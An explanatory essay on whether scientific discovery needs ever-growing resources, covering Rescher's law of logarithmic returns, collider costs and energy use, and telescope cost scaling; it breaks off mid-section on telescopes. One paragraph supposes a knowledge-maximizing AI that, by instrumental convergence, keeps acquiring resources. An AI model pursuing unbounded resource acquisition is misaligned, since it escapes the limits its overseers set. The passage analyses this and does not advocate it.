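# Does Frontier Scientific Discovery Require Ever-Growing Material and Energy Resources?

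## What it means for discovery to need more resources

Scientific research takes money, skilled labour, equipment, energy and computing, and over the past two centuries scientists have used more and more of nearly all of them. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether discovery requires this growth. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote about the economy of research in 1879. In 1960 Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer of the statistical study of science, concluded that science normally grows exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. *Big and Small* (2010), which recounts Price's work, adds that no such growth can go on indefinitely. In 1978 Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, built a general theory on the same facts, arguing that each further round of major findings needs more powerful and more expensive instruments.

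A frontier discovery is a finding that the previous generation could not have made with its own instruments, data or methods. Measuring the boiling point of one more ordinary liquid adds a fact to science but does not meet this definition. By definition, a frontier discovery needs something new, but the new instrument, data or method does not necessarily require more material or energy than the old one did. Most of the dispute is about whether it does.

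### Four kinds of rising cost

"Science needs ever more resources" can mean at least four different things.

Saying that discovery needs more resources can mean that total cost, the amount a field spends altogether, is rising, or that unit cost, the cost of a fixed quantity of output such as one measurement of a given precision, is rising. Total cost can rise while unit cost falls. For example, a field that halves the cost of a measurement and then makes five times as many spends two and a half times as much. Rescher's *Moral issues relating to the economics of new knowledge* raises the possibility that the unit cost of results is rising in medical research, in which case even a large increase in investment will not bring a corresponding increase in output.

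Research spending is a poor guide to energy and material use, partly because much of it goes to salaries. A hypothetical mathematics institute and computing centre might each spend $10 million a year. The institute spends nearly all of its budget on staff and $100,000 on electricity, while the centre spends $4 million on electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the institute uses 1 million kilowatt-hours and the centre 40 million. Price changes also distort comparisons over time. If wages across the economy double, the institute's budget roughly doubles without any increase in its energy use. If the price of electricity halves, the centre can use twice as much for the same money.

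Economists' measures of research effort have the same limitation, because they usually combine different inputs by weighting them by cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, computes the growth of research effort as an average of the growth rates of human labour and two uses of computing, weighted by the share of spending on each. Suppose a laboratory spends 70% of its budget on labour, which grows by 2% a year, and 30% on computing, which grows by 30%. Its effort grows by 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4%. Effort would grow at the same rate in a laboratory with no computers whose staff grew by 10.4%. This is a reasonable way to measure effort, but it doesn't show how much energy either laboratory uses. Even the 30% growth in computing isn't enough to work out the growth in energy use, since newer chips do more calculations per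 joule.

The last meaning is that research takes a rising share of the world's output. This is the one kind of growth that cannot continue forever, because a share cannot exceed 100%. If research spending and the economy both grow by 3% a year, spending doubles in about 23 years, but its share of output stays constant and so does the burden on the rest of the economy. If research spending grows by 4% a year and the economy by 3%, the share doubles in about 72 years.

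### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Greater efficiency does not always reduce the use of a resource. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 measurements a year and each one uses 100 kilowatt-hours, for a total of 100,000. A better instrument cuts the energy per measurement to 10 kilowatt-hours. Researchers who could not afford measurements before now request them, and the laboratory makes 30,000 a year. Its total energy use triples to 300,000 kilowatt-hours.

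This is an extreme case of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes a resource cheaper to use, so people use more of it and cancel part or all of the expected saving. When the extra use exceeds the saving, as it does here, economists call it backfire or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal. In the laboratory, the new instrument saves energy overall only if it makes fewer than 10,000 measurements.

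The laboratory could have gone on making 1,000 measurements for a tenth of the energy. Growing electricity use is therefore not, on its own, evidence that discovery needs more electricity. It is evidence only if the extra 29,000 measurements were necessary to find something. They sometimes are when independent random errors limit precision. The error then shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so 30 times as many measurements make the result about 5.5 times as precise, and an effect too faint for 1,000 measurements may show up in 30,000. In other cases, the extra measurements only answer more questions of the old kind, and total energy use is higher because people chose to make more measurements.

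### Rescher's argument for technological escalation

Rescher claims that discovery necessarily requires more resources, which is a stronger claim than the rebound effect could establish. Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, starts from human biology. Evolution fitted people to observe a narrow range of conditions: moderate temperatures, ordinary pressures, and objects neither very small nor very distant. Rescher treats temperature, pressure, electric charge, field strength and similar quantities as the dimensions of a space, and compares science to exploring that space outward from a "home base". Near home, people can make discoveries with their unaided senses, and over time they find what those senses can detect.

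To go further, scientists need instruments. Rescher groups these into technological levels, each roughly ten times better than the last in precision, sensitivity, energy or some other capacity. Each level makes a new region of the space accessible, and scientists work through the major findings there. Eventually, more work with the same equipment yields nothing major, a state Rescher calls discovery saturation, and researchers have to move up a level. The remaining regions are farther away, harder to reach and more expensive to explore. Rescher compares the process to an arms race against nature, in which the weapons of the last war are no use in the next one.

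In most industries, costs fall as producers repeat the same work. Frontier research benefits little from this, because there is little reason to repeat a discovery except to check it. Rescher borrows the example of the emanation electroscope, which physicists invented around 1900 to measure how quickly a radioactive gas decays. For years only research laboratories had one. Graduate students were using it by the mid-1930s and college students by 1949, and later a cheap commercial model began to reach high schools. By then the research laboratories had stopped using theirs. The measurement had become much cheaper, which helped schools but did not lower the cost of the next discovery.

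Physical limits make the difficulty of further progress rise faster. No particle can exceed the speed of light, and no refrigerator can reach absolute zero. Rescher holds that each step towards such a limit is exponentially harder than the one before.

The argument has two weak points. The first is the assumption that significant phenomena are spread evenly through the space, so that a better instrument will always find something. Rescher more or less takes this for granted, but without it a costly new level might reveal nothing. The second is the step from "a new level" to "a more expensive level". A remote region is expensive to reach with today's technology, but scientists do not pay for all the technology they use. According to *Big and Small*, most scientific advances follow technical innovation in other areas of science. A field may be able to buy an instrument cheaply that it could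 never have afforded to develop, because another field or a consumer industry has already paid for the development. Rescher's argument establishes that capability has to rise, but whether cost rises with it depends on how quickly capability gets cheaper, which is an empirical question and may vary by field.

### The law of logarithmic returns

Rescher also put the relation between effort and knowledge into a formula:

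K = a log R

Here R is the total of resources spent so far, K is the stock of important knowledge, and a is a constant that fixes the units. With a = 1 and logarithms to base 10, the formula gives these values:

| Resources spent so far (R) | Knowledge (K) | Cost of the latest unit of knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | |
| 100 | 2 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 9,000 |

Each equal step of knowledge costs ten times as much as the step before.

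The formula comes from Rescher's idea of significance, as described in a review of his book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Rescher distinguishes knowledge from information and measures the significance of new information by the ratio of its size to the information already in hand. Ten new pages therefore matter much more to someone who has ten pages than to someone who has a million. If I is the existing information and dI a small addition, the addition contributes dI/I to knowledge, and the sum of all such contributions is the logarithm of I. Relating knowledge to resources requires one more assumption, that information accumulates in proportion to the resources people use to gather it.

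The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* gives the main corollary that when information grows exponentially, knowledge grows only linearly, by the same amount each year. Suppose a field has spent 1,000 units of resources in total and its spending grows by 5% a year. Its cumulative spending then multiplies by ten about every 47 years, and each tenfold increase adds one unit of knowledge, which looks like steady progress to its researchers. If its budget instead stays at 50 units a year, the next unit of knowledge needs another 9,000 units of resources and takes 180 years, and the one after that takes 1,800 years.

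This is why Rescher expected science to slow down. *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981) summarizes the 1978 version of the theory, in which progress had stayed constant only because effort grew exponentially, and knowledge would grow ever more slowly in a zero-growth world. Rescher did not conclude that science would stop. Under a fixed budget the yearly gain in K shrinks towards zero, but a logarithm has no upper limit, so K passes any given value if R grows for long enough. In *Priceless Knowledge?*, Rescher finds no theoretical limit to natural science and argues that the obstacle is what people can afford.

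The slowdown depends heavily on the assumption that links information to spending. Suppose the cost of gathering a unit of data falls by a constant percentage every year. A fixed budget then buys exponentially more data, and by Rescher's formula, knowledge grows linearly with no increase in spending. The slowdown follows only if the cost of information stops falling or falls too slowly.

### A test on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics

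Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested this principle on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, counting researchers as the investment and first-rate contributors as the return. On the whole, the data confirmed the principle. They also confirmed the prediction that the number of results grows more slowly when the standard of quality is higher.

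In the early phases of both disciplines, a square-root law fitted better than the logarithmic one. Under a square-root law, four times the resources bring twice the knowledge, whereas in the logarithmic table above, going from two units of knowledge to four takes a hundred times the resources. Rescher's own writing is not always clear about the difference. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes to *Epistemetrics* both the logarithmic law and the rule that doubling knowledge takes four times the information, but that rule follows from a square-root law.

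Wagner-Döbler also found that the ratio between growth in (logarithmic) investment and growth in first-rate returns varied widely over time, which suggests cycles of fast and slow progress rather than the formula's smooth curve. Nineteenth-century mathematics showed constant or even increasing returns when output was measured in new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors.

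Mathematics and physics behaved alike on the main indicators, which counts somewhat against the exploration model. Mathematicians do not need higher temperatures or stronger fields, so if their returns diminished in the same way as physicists' did, expensive instruments cannot be the whole explanation. There may be a more general cause, such as researchers taking the easier problems first, and the pattern may also come partly from the counting method. The study measured investment in people, so it gives no evidence about energy or materials.

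### Counting discoveries

The most serious weakness of the logarithmic law is that its shape depends on how one counts and weights findings, a choice made before examining any discoveries. Rescher counts new information dI as dI/I, which sums to a logarithm. If he counted it as dI/√I, so that new results lost value more slowly as information accumulated, the sum would be 2√I, a square-root law. If every finding counted equally, knowledge would be proportional to information.

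How much a field's output appears to grow depends heavily on which papers are counted. Suppose its literature grows from 10,000 papers to 1,000,000, a hundredfold increase. If the number of important papers is the square root of the total, it grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. If the number of the very best papers is the base-10 logarithm of the total, it grows only from 4 to 6.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives reasons to doubt that citations are a more objective measure of importance. Rescher treats ideas as tools and estimates their importance by how often people use them. The reviewer objects that a tool uniquely suited to a rare job may matter more than a replaceable one used daily, and that scientists also cite work at length to discredit it. Rescher can answer by appealing to an ideal treatise in which every finding gets the space it deserves. The reviewer replies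 that deciding what this treatise contains already requires judging what is important, and that no data could then overturn the judgement. The reviewer also questions Rescher's claim that progress always makes science more complex, because a new concept can remove old complications, and gives electromagnetic theory as a possible example.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as scientific progress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* explains, Karl Popper saw it as successive theories getting closer to the truth, while Thomas Kuhn saw it as a growing ability to solve problems. A method that solves thousands of practical problems without changing how we understand nature would be a great advance by Kuhn's standard but perhaps a small one by Popper's.

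Some researchers avoid these judgements by measuring practical results. In *Pushing the complexity barrier*, Gros (2012) examined human life expectancy over 170 years and the reliability of weather forecasts over 50, and concluded that results are a "highly sub-linear function" of resources, meaning that results grow much more slowly than resources do. This does not show whether results grow as the square root or the logarithm of resources, since both are sub-linear, and life expectancy also depends on clean water, diet and income. An OECD essay collection describes related work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who estimated research productivity, the output of ideas divided by research effort. They found that in health, constant effort brought steadily smaller gains in years of life saved.

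*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) comes closest to Rescher's picture. It finds that knowledge grows linearly while publications grow faster, with about 9% of scientific output accounting for about 91% of the knowledge. This gives Rescher some support, because a later study reached the same result by a different method. But publications, like salaries, don't measure energy use, and the knowledge gained per paper could fall while the energy used per discovery also falls. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* separates total progress from progress per person. If total progress stays constant while the number of researchers grows, progress per person falls even though science as a whole advances as fast as before.

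If knowledge grows logarithmically with resources, a knowledge-maximizing AI, a hypothetical system whose final goal is to gain as much knowledge as possible, could always gain more by using more resources, but each equal gain would require a fixed multiple of the resources used for the one before. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) treats such diminishing returns as a reason for very advanced AIs to cooperate. However, instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, gives a reason to expect these AIs to keep acquiring resources.

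## Particle colliders

Particle physics probably fits Rescher's idea of technological escalation better than any other science. Its main instrument is the collider, which accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them head-on. In *Ultimate Colliders* (2023), the accelerator physicist Vladimir Shiltsev lists 31 colliders that have operated since the early 1960s. One of the earliest was a ring 4 metres around. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is almost 27 kilometres around, and CERN hopes to build a 91-kilometre ring next.

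### Why small distances take high energies

A wave cannot reveal details much smaller than its wavelength. In quantum mechanics every particle has a wavelength, which shrinks as the particle's momentum grows. For particles moving at nearly the speed of light, the energy E that it takes to resolve a distance L is roughly

E ≈ ħc/L

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, a GeV is a billion electronvolts and a TeV is a trillion. Resolving one femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the radius of a proton) takes about 0.2 GeV. A thousandth of that distance takes 200 GeV, and a ten-thousandth takes 2 TeV.

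Creating heavy particles also requires high energies. To create a particle of mass m, a collision must supply at least the energy mc². For the Higgs boson, discovered at the LHC in 2012, this is about 125 GeV.

These energies are tiny in everyday terms. A 14 TeV collision, the most the LHC was designed for, involves about two millionths of a joule. CERN, however, uses 1.1 to 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year when the LHC is running, according to Shiltsev. *Modern and Future Colliders* (Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2020) estimates that a year of collisions at the LHC's design intensity produces about 5 million Higgs bosons. CERN therefore uses roughly 240 kilowatt-hours for each one. The minimum energy physically required for a collision accounts for almost none of this electricity. Nearly all of it is used to concentrate energy in single particles, steer them, and produce enough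 collisions for rare events to show up.

### Two beams instead of one

For the first half of the twentieth century, physicists fired one beam at a stationary target. This wastes most of the beam's energy, because the debris has to keep moving forward to conserve momentum. When a proton of 7,000 GeV hits a proton at rest, only about 120 GeV is available to make new particles. When two such protons collide head-on, their momenta cancel and all 14,000 GeV is available.

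The available energy in a fixed-target experiment grows only as the square root of the beam energy. Matching the LHC's collision energy with a fixed target would take a beam about 14,000 times as energetic as one of the LHC's. With the LHC's magnets, the ring would be about 370,000 kilometres around, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The Norwegian engineer Rolf Wideröe filed a patent on colliding beams in 1943, and three teams had colliders working by the mid-1960s. Colliding beams reduced the tunnel length needed by more than any later improvement in magnets, but physicists could make this reduction only once.

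### Why the rings grew

In a ring, particles pass the same accelerating equipment many times and gain a little energy on each lap. Magnets bend their path, and the more energetic the particles are, the harder they are to bend. The beam energy that a ring can hold is

E = 0.3 × B × ρ

with E in TeV, the magnetic field B in tesla and the bending radius ρ in kilometres. The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla and its bending radius is 2.8 kilometres, which gives 7 TeV per beam. More energy takes a larger ring or stronger magnets.

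Ordinary iron magnets reach only about 2 tesla, so a ring of them would have to be about 110 kilometres around to match the LHC's energy. Superconducting magnets made such a large ring unnecessary. They also use far less electricity, even though liquid helium has to keep them within a few degrees of absolute zero. Newer superconductors could reach 16 tesla, and some materials perhaps 20 to 40, so physicists may again be able to raise collision energy without lengthening the tunnel.

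Electrons present a different problem because charged particles radiate energy when their path bends. The loss per lap is proportional to the fourth power of the particle's energy and inversely proportional to the ring's radius, so doubling the energy in the same ring makes the loss 16 times larger. In CERN's Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which used the present LHC tunnel until 2000, each 104.5 GeV particle lost 3.4 GeV per lap. Protons of the same energy lose about ten trillion times less because they are much heavier, which is why the highest-energy rings use them. But Shiltsev (2015), in *Crystal Ball*, expected radiation to rule out even proton rings beyond about 100 TeV.

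Protons have their own disadvantage, because each proton's energy is shared among its quarks and gluons. A collision between two of these constituents typically has a tenth to a seventh of the protons' combined energy, or 1.4 to 2 TeV of the LHC's 14 TeV. Electrons have no known parts, so all their energy is available to the collision.

### Growth since the 1960s

The table shows some of the main machines, mostly from Shiltsev's list. An antiparticle has the same mass as its particle and the opposite charge; for example, the positron is the electron's antiparticle.

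| Collider | Years of operation | Particles | Collision energy (GeV) | Circumference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdA, Italy and France | 1964 | electrons and positrons | 0.5 | 4 m |
| ISR, CERN | 1971–80 | protons | 63 | 0.9 km |
| SppS, CERN | 1981–90 | protons and antiprotons | 910 | 6.9 km |
| Tevatron, United States | 1987–2011 | protons and antiprotons | 1,960 | 6.3 km |
| LEP, CERN | 1989–2000 | electrons and positrons | 209 | 26.7 km |
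| SSC, United States | cancelled in 1993 | protons | 40,000 | 87 km |
| LHC, CERN | since 2009 | protons | 13,600 | 26.7 km |

From the ISR to the LHC, collision energy rose more than 200-fold and circumference 28-fold. Energy grew faster than circumference mainly because magnets improved. The Tevatron, for example, was slightly smaller than the SppS but reached twice the energy because its magnets were superconducting.

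Until the early 1990s, the highest collision energy grew about tenfold every decade. Growth then slowed, and the sevenfold increase from the Tevatron to the LHC took 22 years. The main obstacle was cost. The United States stopped building the ISABELLE collider in 1983, and the Soviet UNK project ended in the early 1990s. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas after construction had begun. The SSC would have had nearly three times the energy of the LHC and used about 100 megawatts of electricity. Its estimated cost had reached $11.8 billion, or $19 billion to $25 billion in 2014 dollars.

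The LHC survived similar resistance. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, writes that CERN reduced its permanent staff by roughly 800 to absorb the collider's cost, and that the United States contributed about half a billion dollars. The LHC was also cheaper, partly because it reused LEP's tunnel and CERN's existing accelerators. The magnets that engineers developed for the cancelled projects helped lower the cost per TeV of later colliders.

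### What a collider costs

Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, compared 17 large accelerators, ten of which existed only as designs. He converted their costs to 2014 dollars and a common accounting method, and found that a simple formula came within about 30% of them:

cost = α(L/10 km)^½ + β(E/1 TeV)^½ + γ(P/100 MW)^½

L is the total length of tunnel, E the collision energy and P the electric power of the site. The coefficients α and γ are each $2 billion. The coefficient β depends on the technology. It is $2 billion for superconducting magnets and $10 billion for superconducting cavities, which accelerate particles with radio waves.

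Applying the formula to the LHC, as if CERN had built everything on an empty site, and to a 100 TeV proton ring gives the following costs:

| | LHC on a new site | 100 TeV ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tunnel length | 27 km | 100 km |
| Electric power | 40 MW | 400 MW |
| Cost of tunnels and buildings | $3.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Cost of magnets and other accelerator parts | $7.5 billion | $20 billion |
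| Cost of power infrastructure | $1.3 billion | $4 billion |
| Total | about $12 billion | about $30 billion |

The larger ring has seven times the LHC's energy for 2.5 times the money. Its cost per TeV is about $0.3 billion, compared with almost $0.9 billion for the LHC, so unit cost falls if a TeV is the right unit. If each tenfold reduction in the distance probed counts as an equal step in knowledge, the formula implies logarithmic returns, with each step costing about 3.2 times as much as the last. That is less than the factor of ten in the earlier illustration of Rescher's law.

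The square roots are partly a simplification. Shiltsev's original fit for power infrastructure was close to linear, with an exponent of 1.0 ± 0.2, but he changed the exponent to one half so that all three terms had the same form. With the original fit, the totals become about $11.5 billion and $33 billion, and the ratio rises from 2.5 to 2.9. This makes little difference for a 100 TeV ring, but a linear term would eventually dominate the cost of much larger machines.

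Technical progress probably explains some of the saving as well. The more powerful accelerators in the sample were often newer and used better technology, so the formula does not show what happens when engineers scale up a fixed design. In that case, material grows in proportion to collision energy. The LHC has 1,232 main bending magnets of about 35 tonnes each, or 43,000 tonnes in all. Reaching 100 TeV with the same magnets would take about 8,800 of them, weighing some 300,000 tonnes, in a ring about 190 kilometres around.

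Electricity use is harder to compare. In the model's inputs, power rises tenfold, from 40 to 400 megawatts. But the whole CERN site, including the detectors, the buildings and the smaller accelerators that feed the LHC, averages about 200 megawatts while the LHC is running. A 400-megawatt site would use only twice that.

Accelerator experts are also scarce. Shiltsev cites a rule of thumb that one expert can sensibly spend $1 million a year, and estimates that there are no more than 1,500 worldwide. At that rate, a $30 billion project would occupy all of them for 20 years.

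### The Future Circular Collider

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider (FCC), would have two stages in one 91-kilometre tunnel, about 200 metres underground. The FCC-ee would collide electrons with positrons at up to 365 GeV from the mid-2040s. A proton collider, the FCC-hh, could replace it in the 2070s.

The FCC-ee shows how radiation determines the size of an electron ring. Its beams would have 1.75 times the energy of LEP's. In LEP's tunnel, each particle would therefore lose about 32 GeV per lap, more than nine times as much as LEP's particles did. The FCC-ee's ring would be 3.4 times as long, which would reduce the loss to about 9 GeV.

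CERN estimates the cost of the FCC-ee at 15.3 billion Swiss francs. Scientific American's *New Plan for Particle Physics Megaproject Leaves out Funding Details* (2025) puts the FCC-hh at another 18.8 billion, assuming 85 TeV, which today's magnets could reach. Better magnets might raise this to 120 TeV. Together, the two stages would cost about $39 billion. Shiltsev's estimate of $30 billion for a 100 TeV ring is around $41 billion when adjusted for US inflation since 2014, so the old model still gives a reasonable idea of the scale, although the projects and accounting methods differ.

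The FCC-ee would use an estimated 1.1 to 1.8 TWh of electricity a year, depending on its collision energy. CERN uses 1.1 to 1.3 TWh in a year when the LHC runs, about as much as 400,000 people use at the world average. The LHC has been shut since the summer for an upgrade and is due to run again from 2030 to 2041. Because the FCC-ee would start after that, most of its electricity use would replace the LHC's. In *Feasibility Study for the Future Circular Collider is now finalized* (2025), CERN expects new technology to cut the FCC-ee's power consumption by 30 to 40%.

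On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, unanimously adopted a strategy that names the FCC-ee as the preferred next machine, but it did not approve construction. CERN's management must now develop a funding plan so that the Council can decide by 2028 whether to build it (CERN, 2026).

CERN's then director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, said in 2025 that the existing budget could cover 65% of the first stage, which leaves more than 5 billion francs unfunded. Fountas (2026), in *Regrouping for success*, counts €860 million in private pledges and €3 billion for the FCC in the European Commission's draft budget. Even if all of this money arrives, the first stage will still be 1.5 to 2 billion francs short.

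Several governments have little money to spare. Kahle's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported in October that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, had questioned whether the project was affordable. A reduced FCC-ee with two detectors instead of four would save only about 15%, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026), because digging the tunnel accounts for more than a third of the cost.

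### Whether more energy would bring discoveries

Particle physicists cannot assume, as Rescher did, that a more powerful instrument will find something. Before the LHC, they had a strong theoretical reason to expect a discovery. Without the Higgs boson or something similar at energies up to about 1 TeV, their equations gave some collisions a probability above 100%. They have no comparable argument for expecting a discovery at 100 TeV.

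The best argument for higher-energy colliders is that the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, is incomplete. Canelli points out that it doesn't explain dark matter or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, and suggests that the SSC might have revealed phenomena that are still out of reach. But physicists can't infer from these gaps what collision energy would reveal the answers. Dark matter might consist of particles too heavy for a 100 TeV collider to produce, or of light ones that interact too weakly for any collider to detect.

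The LHC's record since 2012 partly supports the sceptics. It has found many new combinations of known quarks, including a relative of the proton in March 2026, but no confirmed elementary particle beyond the Standard Model. A search at higher energies might not find one either. That result would still be a frontier discovery in the sense used here, because the LHC could not have produced it and it would rule out many theories, but this does not settle whether it would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

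The case for the FCC-ee depends more on precise measurement than on finding new particles, since its collisions would have far less energy than the LHC's. It would make nearly 3 million Higgs bosons in about 15 years, fewer than the LHC makes in one, but electron collisions produce much less debris, so the bosons can be measured more precisely. Particles too heavy for the FCC-ee to create could slightly change how the Higgs boson decays. Supporters therefore expect these measurements to provide indirect evidence of physics at higher energies, or at least a stricter test of the Standard Model.

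Many critics accept this goal but object to the price. Riordan, in *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky* (2026), wants a machine for studying the Higgs boson but doubts that countries outside CERN will pay the hoped-for third of the FCC's cost. They paid just under 12% of the LHC's material costs. John Womersley, a former British delegate to the Council, compared the two-stage FCC to a "70-year mortgage". Riordan's cheapest alternative, LEP3, would put an electron collider back in the LHC tunnel for less than €5 billion. It could reach at most 240 GeV, enough to make Higgs bosons but not pairs of top quarks, the heaviest known particles. CERN's strategy group considers the alternatives scientifically inferior, but if Riordan is right about LEP3, physicists could get a substantial part of the science for about a third of the money.

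### More data at the same energy

Physicists can also upgrade a collider to produce more collisions. The LHC's current upgrade will increase its collision rate about fivefold for roughly $1 billion, a tenth of what the LHC would cost to build today.

More data also makes heavier particles detectable, because in a few proton collisions, two constituents carry an unusually large share of the energy. Shiltsev and Zimmermann give a rough rule that the mass of the heaviest particle a proton collider can discover grows as E^(2/3) × N^(1/6), where E is the collider's energy and N is the amount of data. Five times the data raises this mass by about 31%, which is a good return on $1 billion. More data can therefore cheaply replace a small increase in energy, but it is a poor substitute for a large one, because doubling the mass would take 64 times the data or 2.8 times the energy.

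### Tabletop experiments

Some experiments look for heavy particles without creating them. In quantum theory, these particles can still slightly alter the properties of lighter ones. One such property is the electron's electric dipole moment, a slight displacement of its charge along the axis of its spin. The Standard Model predicts a value far too small for current instruments to detect, but many theories with new heavy particles predict a larger one.

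To look for an electric dipole moment in the electron, physicists put electrons in a strong electric field and measure how fast their spins rotate. A dipole moment would make this rate change when the field reverses relative to the spin. The strongest usable fields are inside molecules, so in 2023 a group at JILA, a research institute in Colorado, trapped charged molecules of hafnium fluoride and followed their spins for up to about three seconds. The group found no dipole moment larger than 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰ electron charge-centimetres. The experiment fits in an ordinary laboratory, yet for broad classes of theories it constrains new particles with masses above 10 TeV, beyond the direct reach of the LHC.

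In simple theories, the dipole moment is inversely proportional to the square of the new particle's mass, so searching for a particle ten times as heavy requires a measurement 100 times as precise. Achieving that precision only by repeating the measurement would require 10,000 times the data. Better molecules and longer observation times have so far provided much of the improvement with fewer resources.

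These experiments cannot replace most of what a collider does. They detect only particles that affect electrons through interactions that would look different if time ran backward, so they could not have discovered the Higgs boson of the Standard Model. A positive result would show that something new exists without identifying it, because a heavy particle with a strong effect on the electron and a lighter one with a weak effect can produce the same dipole moment. It would still give physicists a specific reason to expect a discovery at 100 TeV, which they now lack.

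### Muon colliders

A muon is about 207 times as heavy as an electron, so in a ring it radiates almost two billion times less than an electron of the same energy. Like the electron, it has no known parts, which makes all its energy available in a collision. A 10 TeV muon collider could therefore explore roughly the same energy range as a proton collider of 70 to 100 TeV.

Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders*, evaluated this and many other proposals for the US particle physics community. Their estimates include the following, in 2021 dollars:

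| Proposal | Collision energy | Construction cost | Electric power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCC-hh, protons | 100 TeV | $30–50 billion | about 560 MW |
| Muon collider | 10 TeV | $12–18 billion | about 300 MW |
| Plasma accelerator driven by particle beams, electrons | 15 TeV | $18–50 billion | about 620 MW |
| Plasma accelerator driven by lasers, electrons | 15 TeV | $18–80 billion | about 1,000 MW |

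On these figures, a muon collider would save about half the electricity and more than half the money. But muons decay, on average after two millionths of a second at rest, or about a tenth of a second at 5 TeV, where relativity slows their decay. They also start out as a diffuse cloud, which engineers have to compress into a narrow beam almost at once. The MICE experiment in Britain demonstrated the first step of this compression in 2020. Roser and colleagues expected development to take more than ten more years, and the first results to be more than 25 years away. If it works, a muon collider could replace the FCC-hh for many purposes, but it would not replace the FCC-ee for precise measurements at lower energies.

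### Plasma acceleration

Researchers are developing plasma acceleration to make colliders shorter. A pulse of laser light or particles passes through a plasma, a gas of free electrons and ions, and pushes the electrons aside. The separated charges create an electric field that can accelerate particles just behind the pulse. Experiments have reached fields of about 10 billion volts per metre, around 100 times those in the best conventional equipment. With fields this strong, a short, straight machine could accelerate electrons without the radiation losses of a ring.

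Plasma accelerators can give particles high energy over a short distance, but a collider would need many plasma stages because each adds only a few GeV. Shiltsev calculates that a 500 TeV machine would need 100,000 stages, each passing on much more than 99.999% of the particles. The estimates in the table also show that a shorter machine does not necessarily use less electricity.

One reason is that the processes physicists look for often become rarer in proportion to the square of the energy. At ten times the energy, a collider needs 100 times the collision rate to see as many of them. In a machine that uses each beam once, with equally well-focused beams and the same number of pulses, the collision rate is proportional to P²/E, where P is beam power and E is energy. The power needed therefore grows as E^(3/2), or about 32-fold for ten times the energy. Better focusing or more efficient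 equipment can reduce the power needed, but Shiltsev expects such improvements to help only a little as energy increases by another factor of 100 or more.

The most extreme proposal is an 11,000-kilometre proton ring around the Moon, with a thousand times the LHC's collision energy. It would need 20,000 to 50,000 TWh of electricity a year, about 17,000 to 42,000 times as much as CERN uses. Shiltsev instead proposes accepting fewer collisions. A linear collider could accelerate muons through the dense plasma inside crystals to about 1,000 TeV, on a site with roughly CERN's present power supply. It would produce so few collisions that physicists could study only the more common processes.

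## Telescopes and gravitational-wave detectors

A collider has to create the particles that physicists study, but a telescope collects light that already reaches the Earth from stars and galaxies. A large observatory therefore runs on a few megawatts of electricity, compared with about 200 for CERN. Astronomers mainly pay for size. The largest optical telescopes in use have mirrors 8 to 10 metres wide, and astronomers are designing or building three with mirrors of 25 to 39 metres.

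### What a wider mirror provides

A mirror of diameter D collects light in proportion to its area, which scales as D², so doubling the diameter quadruples the light collected per second.

A wider mirror can also give sharper images. Light spreads slightly when it passes through any opening, an effect called diffraction, so a telescope turns even a perfect point of light into a small disc. The disc's angular width is about

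θ ≈ λ/D

where λ is the wavelength and θ is in radians. This is the diffraction limit. For near-infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, a 10-metre telescope could separate two stars 0.02 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and a 39-metre telescope could separate two stars 0.005 arcseconds apart.

Turbulence in the air blurs stars to about half an arcsecond even at good sites, so without correction a 39-metre telescope makes images no sharper than a 20-centimetre one. Adaptive optics removes much of the blur. A sensor measures how the air has distorted the light of a reference star, hundreds of times a second, and a computer bends a thin mirror to cancel the distortion. If there is no bright star near the target, astronomers create an artificial one with a laser that makes sodium atoms glow about 90 kilometres up. For three decades engineers mostly added such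 systems to existing telescopes. *Adaptive Optics for Extremely Large Telescopes* (Hippler, 2018) explains that the next generation of telescopes relies on them from the start.

### How cost rises with diameter

Van Belle, Meinel and Meinel (2021), in *The Scaling Relationship Between Telescope Cost and Aperture Size*, compared the inflation-adjusted construction costs of telescopes from the past century. They counted the mirror, structure, dome and site work but not the scientific instruments. Before 1980, cost rose as D^2.77, where D is the aperture diameter, so doubling the diameter multiplied the cost by 6.8. For later telescopes with a single main mirror, cost rose as D^2.46, so doubling the diameter multiplied it by 5.5. They wrote the paper in 2004, so their forecasts for larger telescopes can now be checked.

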